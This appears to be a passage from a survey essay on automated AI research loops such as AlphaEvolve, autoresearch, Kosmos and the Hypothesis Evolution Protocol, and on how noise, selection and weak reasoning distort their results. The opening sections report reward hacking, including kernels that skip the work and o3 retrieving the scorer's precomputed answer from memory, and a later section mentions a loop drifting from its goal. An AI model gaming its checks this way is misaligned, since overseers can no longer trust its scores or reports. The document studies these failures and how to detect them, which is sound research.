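Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines it as improving an easily measured stand-in for the goal without improving the goal. It can happen without any intent to deceive. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits a gap in the scorer by chance, a search over a million candidates will contain about ten that do, and the loop will keep them if they score highest. A kernel that skips the work can outscore every legitimate improvement, because legitimate kernels still have to do the work.

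Once an exploit is in the database, the loop builds on it. Suppose an island has 20 groups of programs, of which 19 score 1 and the exploit scores 5. Under FunSearch's formula with $T = 1$, the software picks the exploit about 74% of the time. Resets then spread it to other islands. With ten islands, the one that contains the exploit survives the first reset, and on average one of the five emptied islands restarts from the exploit. The number of affected islands roughly doubles with each reset, which happens every four hours, and after about four resets the exploit is on every island.

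The prompts in Sakana's revised system could have a similar effect. They list up to five kernels that passed the correctness check, from slowest to fastest, to help the model notice what makes a kernel fast. If an exploit passes the check, it appears last, as the fastest kernel, and the prompt leads the model to imitate it. The database doesn't record why a kernel is fast, so nothing warns the model or a researcher reading the scores about the exploit.

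A better model can also look for a gap in the scorer directly. The evaluation organisation METR reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel. o3's program searched the memory of the running test for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it.

Mathematical scorers can be exploited too. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the scorer estimated areas under a curve numerically. Such an estimate uses the curve's values only at certain points and can miss what happens between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing extremely irregular curves that exploited this weakness. The researchers could tell that the scores were impossibly high because mathematicians had already proved an upper limit. On related problems, they allowed only step functions with a fixed step width, and AlphaEvolve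 found real improvements.

Designing the scorer can therefore be much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem.

### Exact checks and tests

How far a result can be trusted depends on whether anyone can check it without relying on the original scorer:

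| Result | What the loop's scorer tested | Check outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 vectors | The rule, exactly | Anyone can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that no third vector completes a zero sum |
| 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications | A formula with coefficients rounded to whole or half numbers | Expanding the formula must give the exact product |
| 593 touching spheres | Overlaps, up to tiny rounding errors | A mathematical argument turns the near-solution into an exact one |
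| Google's scheduling rule | Performance in a simulation of past workloads | More recent workloads, then measurements in the data centres |
| Faster FlashAttention | Agreement with the old code on random inputs | Experts confirmed that the code is correct for every input |

The first three results hold even if the search produced many exploits, because each final object can be checked on its own. That check doesn't show that 593 spheres is the most that will fit, or that a result is a record, which depends on what others have published.

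A formula meant to hold in infinitely many cases needs a proof, since a scorer can test only some of them. AlphaEvolve found new Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces whose size depends on a prime number. The scorer measured them for many primes. Google's Deep Think system then wrote a general proof for a three-dimensional construction, and another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

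Gains in speed and efficiency have no such proof. Experts could confirm that the FlashAttention code gives the correct output for every input, but the 32% speedup applies to one model configuration on one kind of hardware. The evidence for the scheduling rule is good because Google measured the gain again after putting the rule into use.

Without such a second measurement, a program's score can rise while a drop in its performance on other tests goes unnoticed. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a programming contest's public tests and scored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

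## Autoresearch: keep a change if one number improves

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in which an agent works overnight on the program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. It keeps only one program, while AlphaEvolve and similar systems keep a database of them. Many people have since copied or extended this loop, which is simple enough that anyone can calculate how often it will accept a change that does nothing.

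### One file, five minutes, one number

The agent may edit `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, but not `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. Karpathy says this score makes comparisons between architectures fair because, unlike a score per token (a chunk of text that the model reads), it does not depend on how long the tokens are.

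Every training run lasts five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. Making each training step faster leaves time for more steps, so a change can improve the score through speed as well as better learning. The best program therefore depends on the machine, and Karpathy warns that people with different hardware can't compare their scores.

The agent keeps or undoes changes using Git, a tool that stores successive versions of a program. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a summary of the original instructions, the agent commits a change (saves it as the new current version) if the score improved, and otherwise resets the file to the previous version. If a run crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and then gives up. It never stops to ask a person what to do.

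The record is a table called `results.tsv`, with one line per experiment. Each line gives the program version, the score, the peak memory use, a status of keep, discard or crash, and a short description. After a reset, the rejected code is no longer in the file, so this description is the main evidence of what the agent tried. Each score comes from a single run, so the table has no column for the number of runs.

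### What the loop found

In one early session, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9773 over 89 experiments. Another session started by applying earlier findings and reached 0.9697 after 126, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*. Fortune (2026) describes a longer run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied the changes to a network with twice as many layers, the time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in another project on fast training, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

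The loop can also show which parts of the program matter. The blog The New Guard describes a run of 94 experiments in which the agent began by removing each component of the model in turn. Removing the Muon optimiser, which updates the network's weights, worsened the score most, raising it by 0.171 (lower is better).

The method also works outside machine learning. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. Liquid became 53% faster, and the agent ran the existing test suite to check that it still worked. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divides the work among several agents. The agents used known techniques to improve all three training programs they started from.

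Critics told Fortune that Karpathy had partly rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have used for years. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this. They extracted 14 settings from `train.py` and gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each, with three repeats. Some methods could change only the 14 settings, while Karpathy's agent could also rewrite the code. The table shows some of the results, from a starting score of about 0.991:

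| Method | Best score, mean of three searches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

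TPE and CMA-ES are classical methods that use past scores to estimate which settings are worth trying. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent effectively tied the best classical method. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent falls short even with this model, but the difference is 0.0002, far smaller than the variation between searches. The models are also several generations old. The clearer result is that combining CMA-ES with a language model worked best. The language model received CMA-ES's current estimates on 30% of the trials and nearly always replaced the suggested settings with its own.

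Some models also used the record poorly in this experiment. Two other methods based on Qwen3.5-27B had the full history of trials, including those that ran out of memory, yet 48% and 61% of their own trials ran out of memory. The rate was 56% for random search, which ignores the history, and 11% for TPE. It was 5% for the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6, so stronger models seem to avoid this problem.

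### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose the agent measures a baseline and then tries 100 changes that have no effect. The scores differ only through independent noise, and the loop keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. Each of the first $k$ scores is equally likely to be the best of them, so the $k$-th score sets a new record with probability $1/k$. The baseline is the first score, and the expected number of accepted changes is

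$$\sum_{k=2}^{101}\frac{1}{k} = H_{101}-1 \approx 4.2,$$

where $H_{101}$ is the harmonic number $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{101}$. The amount of noise makes no difference, because only the order of the scores counts. The chance that the loop accepts nothing is 1 in 101. On average, two of the acceptances come in the first ten changes and only 0.7 in the last fifty. A chart of the best score therefore improves quickly and then levels off, much as it would if the agent had found several real improvements and then run out of ideas.

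Real improvements cause the loop to accept even more useless changes. After a large real gain, the new best score is a single measurement that depends little on luck, so useless changes can easily beat it again. If three large gains are evenly spaced among the 100 useless changes, the expected number of useless changes accepted rises to $4(H_{26}-1) \approx 11.4$. The log would then contain about 14 kept changes, only three of which are real improvements.

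Garry's List reproduces Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments, in which the agent kept 15 changes. One was "add 5% warmup", which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Karpathy later noted that this change had not reproduced in another session, and that the random seed 137 had not helped there either. If a loop keeps a new seed because the score improved, that improvement is due to chance.

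An accepted change also influences what the agent tries next. Its log entry contains a description and the label "keep", but nothing that distinguishes luck from a real effect. The agent may then try a longer warm-up, or other changes that make the start of training gentler. Meanwhile, the useless code stays in the program, and every later experiment builds on it.

The lucky score also makes the loop more likely to reject real improvements. After 100 useless changes, selection inflation makes the best score look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the program really is. If the agent then finds a change with a real benefit of 2 standard deviations, its score will beat the record only about 31% of the time. It would beat an accurate score for the current program 98% of the time. When the change fails, a good idea is labeled "discard" in the log, which gives the agent a reason not to try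 it again.

Reruns with new seeds help with both problems. The loop could first rerun the current program several times to get an accurate average. If a change's first score beats that average by at least one standard deviation, the loop could rerun the change four times and keep it only if the average of the new runs also beats the current program's average by that much. Of 100 useless changes, about 16 would get reruns and 0.4 would pass. Those reruns would add 64 runs and take a little over five hours. The change with a real benefit of 2 standard deviations would pass 82% of the time.

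New seeds, like the second AI Scientist's repeats, can't correct for a change that happens to suit the validation texts. Doing so requires a fresh test set. Karpathy's move to a larger network served a similar purpose, since the changes had to work in a new setting. But he tested all 20 together, and a few useless ones would hardly have affected the result.

Noise can explain only a small part of the improvement of 0.028 bits per byte in Karpathy's 126-experiment session. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repeated some of its runs and estimated the noise at 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte. If that is the standard deviation, the best of 100 useless changes would appear to beat the baseline by only about 0.001.

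### Searching near the current best

A loop that accepts only improvements also tends to search near its current program. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the agent that chose among the 14 settings soon stayed within a narrow range. Its consecutive trials were, on average, about a seventh as far apart as TPE's, and its final score was barely better than its starting score.

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked this narrowing in a version of autoresearch that ran for 500 turns on each of four tasks: training a small language model, teaching one to follow instructions, teaching one to solve arithmetic word problems, and improving a prompt program. They grouped the proposed changes by meaning and found that the number of active groups fell by 50 to 70%. The edited lines of code stayed as varied as before, so someone who looked only at the code could think the agent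 was still trying new things.

By turn 300, the gains on the loop's own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on separate tests. Overfitting may explain only part of this gap, because the separate tests measured somewhat different abilities. For instruction-following, the loop's metric was how often a judge preferred the model's answers, while one of the separate tests was a multiple-choice exam. A real improvement in the preference rate might not raise the exam score by the same number of points.

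He and colleagues then favoured kinds of change that the loop had rarely tried, rejected proposals that resembled recently accepted ones, and checked a separate metric every ten turns. If gains on the loop's own metric exceeded gains on the separate one by too much, the software restored an earlier program. The share of the gain that carried over to data no part of the loop had used rose by 84% in relative terms.

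*Rehearse* (2026) describes a related problem it calls the "confidence cliff", in which the loop's judgement of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as successes accumulate. It proposes ranking several changes before running any, using the results of similar past experiments as evidence. An agent can also leave its task altogether. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an overnight loop that drifted from its assigned goal for twelve hours.

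### A log or a statistical model

In August 2026, Yu and colleagues tested whether a loop does better when a statistical model of past results helps choose the next experiment. Their Large Discovery Model (LDM) adds such a model to autoresearch. The language model lists features of `train.py` that the search can vary, such as network width or learning rate, and proposes candidate experiments. A Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, then predicts each candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is.

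The software runs the candidate with the best combination of predicted score and uncertainty. One formula for this is

$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted reward of candidate $x$ (the score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better), $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the search favours uncertain candidates. The main run used a different formula, expected improvement, which also rewards both. If progress stalls, the language model can add new features to the list.

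This changes what a single lucky result does to the search. If the process has seen only one reward $r$, for one candidate, its estimate for that candidate is

$$\mu = m_0 + \frac{k}{k+\sigma_n^2}\,(r-m_0),$$

where $m_0$ is the reward it expected beforehand, $k$ is the variance it expects among true rewards, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, the model credits the candidate with only half of its apparent gain. More results from similar candidates can then raise or lower the estimate. An unsuccessful run likewise remains in the data as a measurement, where the autoresearch log would label it "discard".

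Yu and colleagues compared LDM with Karpathy's original loop, using the same coding model, the same kind of processor and five-minute runs. Both started from a score of 1.0069. The original loop levelled off at 0.9767 after about 255 runs, while LDM reached 0.9342, an improvement 2.4 times as large.

They also built a stronger loop that relied on the log alone, instructing the agent to review all its results, check whether they supported its last hypothesis, and plan the next experiments accordingly. Over 875 experiments, the agent first made the network larger, then added a low-compute memory for short sequences of tokens, and then made the main network narrower to leave more time for training. These steps brought the score to 0.959. The remaining 500 or so experiments were mostly small adjustments and repeats, and improved it only to 0.956. Based on the agent's own estimate of the noise,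 luck alone could account for about 0.001 of that last gain.

Better use of the log therefore closed about half of the gap between the original loop and LDM. The remaining difference of 0.022 is much too large to be noise in a single training run, and is about five times the largest standard deviation that Ferreira and colleagues found between repeated searches with a code-editing agent. Still, Yu and colleagues show only one search of each kind, so the size of LDM's advantage is uncertain.

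It is also unclear which changes produced the advantage. The paper lists seven changes that LDM kept, but at least four of them, including the Muon optimiser, were already in Karpathy's starting program. The largest gain on the list came from adding a memory for short token sequences, and another came from narrowing the network. The log-only agent found versions of both. LDM may have been better at tuning and combining such ideas than at coming up with them.

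Other tests support using uncertainty. When the software chose candidates only by predicted score, it did well early on but levelled off at a worse result. It also did worse when the language model couldn't add new features during the search. But LDM returns the program with the best single observed score, so selection inflation affects its final score too.

### Predictions fixed in advance

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology tried to prevent drift by changing what the record contains. They had used an autoresearch-style loop to train a simulated four-legged robot to find its way between obstacles, and noticed that the loop kept refining the current best configuration. Their new system, which they presented in August 2026, writes an experiment card for each run. Before training starts, the card must state the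 reason for the experiment, the expected result, and what outcome would prove the prediction wrong. The agents can't change these entries after the run.

The researchers also used a system called kkanbu to record one person's research preferences, such as what counts as real generalisation and which kinds of tuning are uninteresting. Agents consult it when they search the literature, propose an experiment, analyse a result and choose the next direction. To measure its effect, the researchers ran the loop once with kkanbu and once without it, with eleven lines of research in each run.

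The robot trained at one obstacle density and was tested at six. The score gave extra weight to the most crowded rooms, and 100 would mean that the robot always reached its goal. Each experiment ran with one seed first, then with two more if the result looked promising.

Predictions failed in 20 of 27 completed experiments with kkanbu and 19 of 27 without it. In one case, a method scored 2.6 points above its baseline, but the card had required 3 points, so the loop recorded a failure. The threshold was sensible because, with 100 attempts at each density, a policy that succeeds 85% of the time has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the test alone, and most of the baselines came from a single training run.

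The best trained policy came from the version without kkanbu, after two failures. In the first experiment, the robot became less sensitive to its distance sensor, which weakened the only evasive move it had learned. The second experiment, which gave the network more capacity and more incentive to avoid obstacles, also failed. The agents then examined the expert program that the robot was learning to imitate and found that it had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. They added sideways steps and braking to the demonstrations and trained the same network again. It scored 91.0, compared with 78.7 for the baseline.

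A loop that kept only the best score would have discarded the first two experiments and logged at most a line about each. The cards preserved what the agents learned from both. But Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the old loop for comparison, so their conclusion that the cards prevent drift rests partly on their earlier experience with that loop.

The best trained policy with kkanbu scored 88.5, and overall the scores do not favour either version. The preferences had more effect on what the agents tried than on the scores. Five experiments with kkanbu changed the robot's behaviour after training, which none of the 34 experiments without it tried. One of the five added a filter that adjusts the robot's movements when it is heading for an obstacle, and this raised an already trained policy's score from 87.5 to 92.4. The researchers chose the best of five filter settings on the same tests,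 but that probably inflated the gain by no more than a point.

A different researcher operated each version, so some of these differences may come from the operators. The memory in the version without kkanbu also didn't show agents the failures from other lines of research. Agents tried the same change to the reward for braking in four experiments across three lines. Agents on seven lines separately traced their problems to the expert program before an agent on one of those lines corrected it.

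## Kosmos and structured memory

Some of the robot agents at the California Institute of Technology could not see failures from other lines of research. Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, gives all its agents one shared record. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this record a structured world model.

Kosmos studies data that scientists have already collected. Its candidate tasks are analyses and literature searches. No scorer ranks them, so the system has to choose what to do next by interpreting what it has found so far.

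### One cycle of Kosmos

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Data-analysis agents write and run code in notebooks that keep the code and its output together, while literature agents search for and read papers. The system adds summaries of the results to the world model, then queries it to propose tasks for the next cycle.

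A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, which together produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a notebook or a paper.

The world model holds findings from about 200 separate tasks, whereas the first AI Scientist kept a short journal, so Kosmos needs some way to select the findings that matter. Mitchener and colleagues say little about how it organises the entries.

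*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured memory more fully. The system keeps a separate page for each idea, experiment, manuscript and review, with links between related pages. Each page has a state, so an idea can move from "proposed" through "testing" to "validated" or "failed". Before a new entry becomes usable, a program checks its format and a reviewer agent checks whether the evidence supports it. The system quarantines entries that fail, because its memory carries over to later projects and could spread errors to them.

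One Kosmos run shows how findings lead to new tasks. The dataset contained measurements of gene activity in brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months. The objective was to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage appears early, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. An early analysis found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons of old mice. A literature search identified the protein it encodes as a flippase, which helps keep certain lipids on the inner side of the cell membrane.

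Another analysis showed that the gene's activity fell with age. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too. It proposed that one of the lipids ends up on the outside of the neuron, where it signals microglia, the brain's immune cells, to remove the neuron. A final analysis found that genes for detecting this signal were more active in the microglia of old mice.

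The researchers found the same pattern in a second mouse dataset, though weaker, and a similar one in human data. For most of these checks, they asked Edison's own data-analysis agent to test the claim, so the checks are not fully independent. All of the evidence comes from gene activity, so it does not directly show that the lipid is exposed or that microglia remove the neurons.

People had more influence on some results than the description of the loop suggests. In a study of Alzheimer's proteins, the researchers compared the reports after cycles 8 and 35, found the earlier ones more coherent, and rewrote their titles and summaries before Kosmos generated the final report. In the prompt for a solar-cell project, researchers warned that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one measure of performance, and they specified which values to use instead. Scientists cannot intervene during a run,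 so they have to wait until the next one to make a correction like this.

### How accurate the reports are

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
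| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, though it is probably still lower than for data analysis.

The experts checked data analysis statements by trying to reproduce the results. In one refuted statement, Kosmos reported a strong correlation in a group of mice, but it had apparently mixed up some of the animals' values, and the expert found no significant relationship. For synthesis statements, the experts assumed the reported evidence was correct and judged only whether the conclusion followed from it.

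In one synthesis statement that failed, Kosmos compared the share of one kind of lipid in the brains of cooled mice (31.0%) and mice kept warm (30.0%). It interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could help cell membranes work in the cold. Untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group. The expert doubted that so small a change was meaningful or could preserve membrane function.

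Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to Kosmos treating statistically significant results as scientifically important. Evaluators also noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. Another likely reason is that a faulty analysis may crash or give an absurd number, which alerts the agent, while an overstated interpretation produces no error message.

The world model could make this worse, because a summary may combine a measurement with its interpretation, and later tasks build on both. Suppose a conclusion is inferred from two data analyses, and errors occur independently at the rates in the table. The chance that both analyses and the inference are right is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42%. The check used finished reports, so it does not show whether errors accumulate over the cycles.

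Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run was equal to about six months of their own work, and said that longer runs produced more valuable findings. Mitchener and colleagues think the system is valuable mainly because it searches broadly, even though it is not always right. But they have no automatic way to pick out the good findings, and an expert has to spend considerable time on each report.

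### Evidence against a familiar answer

A result can be in the record without affecting the agent's conclusion. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the analysed traces, the agent gathered a result and didn't use it. In 71%, it never updated a stated belief, and only 26% contained a revision in response to contrary evidence.

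These figures come from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all 2024 or 2025 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps, but only from what the agents wrote down. Agents left results unused more often in routine procedures (82%) than in problems that required testing hypotheses (60%). Many results in a routine procedure just confirm that a step worked and need no response.

A stricter test is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes too. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made versions of the data files without the relevant evidence, and versions in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They confirmed every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

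Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, and 83% with no data. In just 41% of cases, an agent answered correctly, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. One question was which gene identifies a type of cell that lines blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still chose it, calling it "the only option left".

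Keeping a textbook answer despite one dataset that contradicts it can be reasonable, since the file might be mislabelled, but a careful scientist would mention the conflict. Zhang and Li also hid the gene names in ten tasks, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but the familiar names had kept many of them from following it.

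Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, tests the same conflict with invented physical laws, and describes it with Bayes' rule, which can be written as:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid F)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(F)}$$

Here $A$ is the altered law, $F$ is the familiar one, and $D$ is the data. The left side shows how strongly an ideal reasoner would favour the altered law after seeing the data. The first fraction on the right compares how likely the data are under each law, and the second compares how plausible the laws seemed beforehand. If the familiar law seemed 100 times as plausible, the data must be more than 100 times as likely under the altered law for the reasoner to favour the altered law.

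In Chauhan's altered worlds, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1. A Claude Code agent received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report an equation. Chauhan scored each equation twice, first on whether it predicted motion the agent had not seen, and then on whether it had the right form:

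| Altered law | Good predictions | Correct law |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other kinds | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In one drag trial, the agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. The linear law still passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. In the gravity trials, most agents found the right exponent. One noticed that the closest point of the orbit kept shifting, which does not happen under the usual law. Their predictions mostly failed anyway, perhaps because small errors in other numbers grew over several orbits.

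Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those used familiar laws, so the results cannot show that the agents did worse because the laws were unfamiliar. Chauhan does not claim this. The spring failures are also hard to interpret because the analysis of whether the data were sufficient to identify each law was unfinished. The drag trial is clearer because the agent had already calculated a better answer than the one it gave.

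### A wrong explanation for a correct result

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, names Kosmos among the systems that researchers usually judge by their outputs, without directly testing whether the explanations are right. Eulig tested an agent using a simulated particle detector in ice. The agent had to find out whether the arrival times of photons (particles of light) can distinguish events caused by muons from those caused by electrons.

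A good measure is the fraction of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this fraction is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. With no hint about what to measure, none of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 found a measure that worked at all the distances. Three of them calculated the fraction of photons that arrive in the first 20 to 25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 metres it was 0.51 for both.

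Muons produce a sharper burst of early light than electrons do, but the three agents explained the difference at 10 metres by saying the opposite. Electron events contain many more photons, including a few very late ones that stretch the total duration, so most of the light falls in the first quarter of that time. The agents' simulated events contained the evidence against their explanation, but none of them calculated the fraction that would have revealed it.

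In another version, the prompt falsely stated that electrons have the higher early fraction. All five agents rejected this based on their data. One of them then overlooked a similar error in its own argument. It chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by claiming a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds for muons, although its own table gave 6.73.

Eulig found a wrong or overgeneralised explanation behind a correct result in 4 of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models. None of the five agents that had to follow a five-step procedure made this error, partly because most of them used photon counts or other measures without offering a physical explanation. Eulig proposes repeating the test under one condition the agent has not examined, which catches claims that are too general. Recalculating with the correct measure, where it is known, catches the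 rest.

### Choosing the next experiment

An agent that interprets its record well must still decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) drew 20 tasks from the records of real drug and genomics laboratories. Each agent received everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and had to commit to a next step. Graders applied 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

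The best of five agents, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across all five, agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound that kills cells produced an unusually strong early signal from a pathway called NF-κB. Nobody had tested whether the signal helped cause the deaths or only accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something that only accompanies the effect. GPT-6 Astra then met 15 of the 20 scoring criteria, up from 4.

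Similar hints corrected the main decision in all five tasks where the researchers tried them, so Astra could use the evidence once a hint directed it there. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, which a working scientist would not, and each task with a hint ran only once.

The low scores partly reflect how Reilly and colleagues built the benchmark. They reworked tasks that a test agent solved too easily, and they count the laboratory's actual decision as correct even though another experiment might have been as good. Their company, Gamow Labs, also offers to produce such tasks for customers. This doesn't easily explain why choosing was so much harder than identifying, since the same agents used the same records for both.

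### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Takahara and Mizoguchi, of the University of Tokyo, tried to make evidence count by changing the form of the record. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which they presented in July 2026. The agent must register each hypothesis together with a belief, the probability it currently gives to the hypothesis being true. It works through seven operations:

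| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `propose_hypothesis` | Registers a hypothesis with a testable prediction, a starting belief and a reason |
| `attach_evidence` | Adds a result that supports, refutes or is inconclusive, and a new belief |
| `transition_hypothesis` | Changes the state, for example from "under test" to "refuted" |
| `refine_hypothesis` | Creates a revised version of a hypothesis |
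| `merge_hypotheses` | Combines several hypotheses into one |
| `list_hypotheses` | Shows all hypotheses with their states and beliefs |
| `get_hypothesis` | Shows the full history of one hypothesis |

The software enforces several rules. The agent can change its belief in a hypothesis only when it attaches evidence. For calculations, it must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its belief is 0.8 or higher, and as refuted only if its belief is 0.2 or lower. If no further test is possible, it can set the hypothesis aside as dormant. It can't refine or merge a hypothesis that has neither evidence nor a verdict, and it can't delete anything from the log.

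One task concerned double perovskites, crystals in which two kinds of metal atom share one set of positions. The agent had to explain why a machine-learned model of atomic forces predicts a particular arrangement of the two metals to be most stable. Its first hypothesis was a textbook mechanism, that the metals' electronic states had to be compatible, and it gave this a belief of 0.50. After tests counted against the hypothesis, the agent lowered its belief to 0.14 and marked the hypothesis refuted.

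The agent then refined the idea, proposing that the two metals might have to complement each other in how they exchange and share electrons. Its belief in this version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, so it rejected this one too and turned to the atoms in the other positions of the crystal. There it found exceptions that became part of its final rule. Another part came from a hypothesis it had doubted at first, that a difference in size or bonding could produce an alternating arrangement even when the metals had equal charges. Two tests raised its belief in this hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83. Its belief in the final rule reached 0.96.

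A reader can follow these steps in the log, but the numbers are the agent's own estimates. By Bayes' rule, a change from 0.50 to 0.14 means that the evidence was about six times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. HEP does not calculate whether the tests were that strong, so an agent that has already chosen a verdict could report whatever number meets the threshold. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough.

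A test of HEP's effect compared three runs using the protocol with three runs of an agent that made and revised plans. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With HEP, recording evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. Much of this difference follows from the design, since one of HEP's operations prompts the agent for a new belief and the planning agent had no equivalent.

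The comparison does not show whether HEP led to better answers. The final rules correctly predicted the preferred structures of compounds the agent had not yet examined, but Takahara and Mizoguchi do not compare this success with the planning agent's. They suggest that programs or a separate agent could take over checking evidence.

How well the protocol works also depends on the model. On one task, GPT-5.5 generated an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them. GPT-4.1 generated four, and in one run it proposed three hypotheses, carried out calculations and never attached the results to any of them.

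### Taking memory away

Researchers can also test a record by removing part of it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that explored a simulated world for 30 hours and kept notes. The researchers deleted every mention of one technique, breaking a rock to get more building blocks, from one agent's files. The agent then built an average of two towers instead of six, a task that needed the technique, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same.

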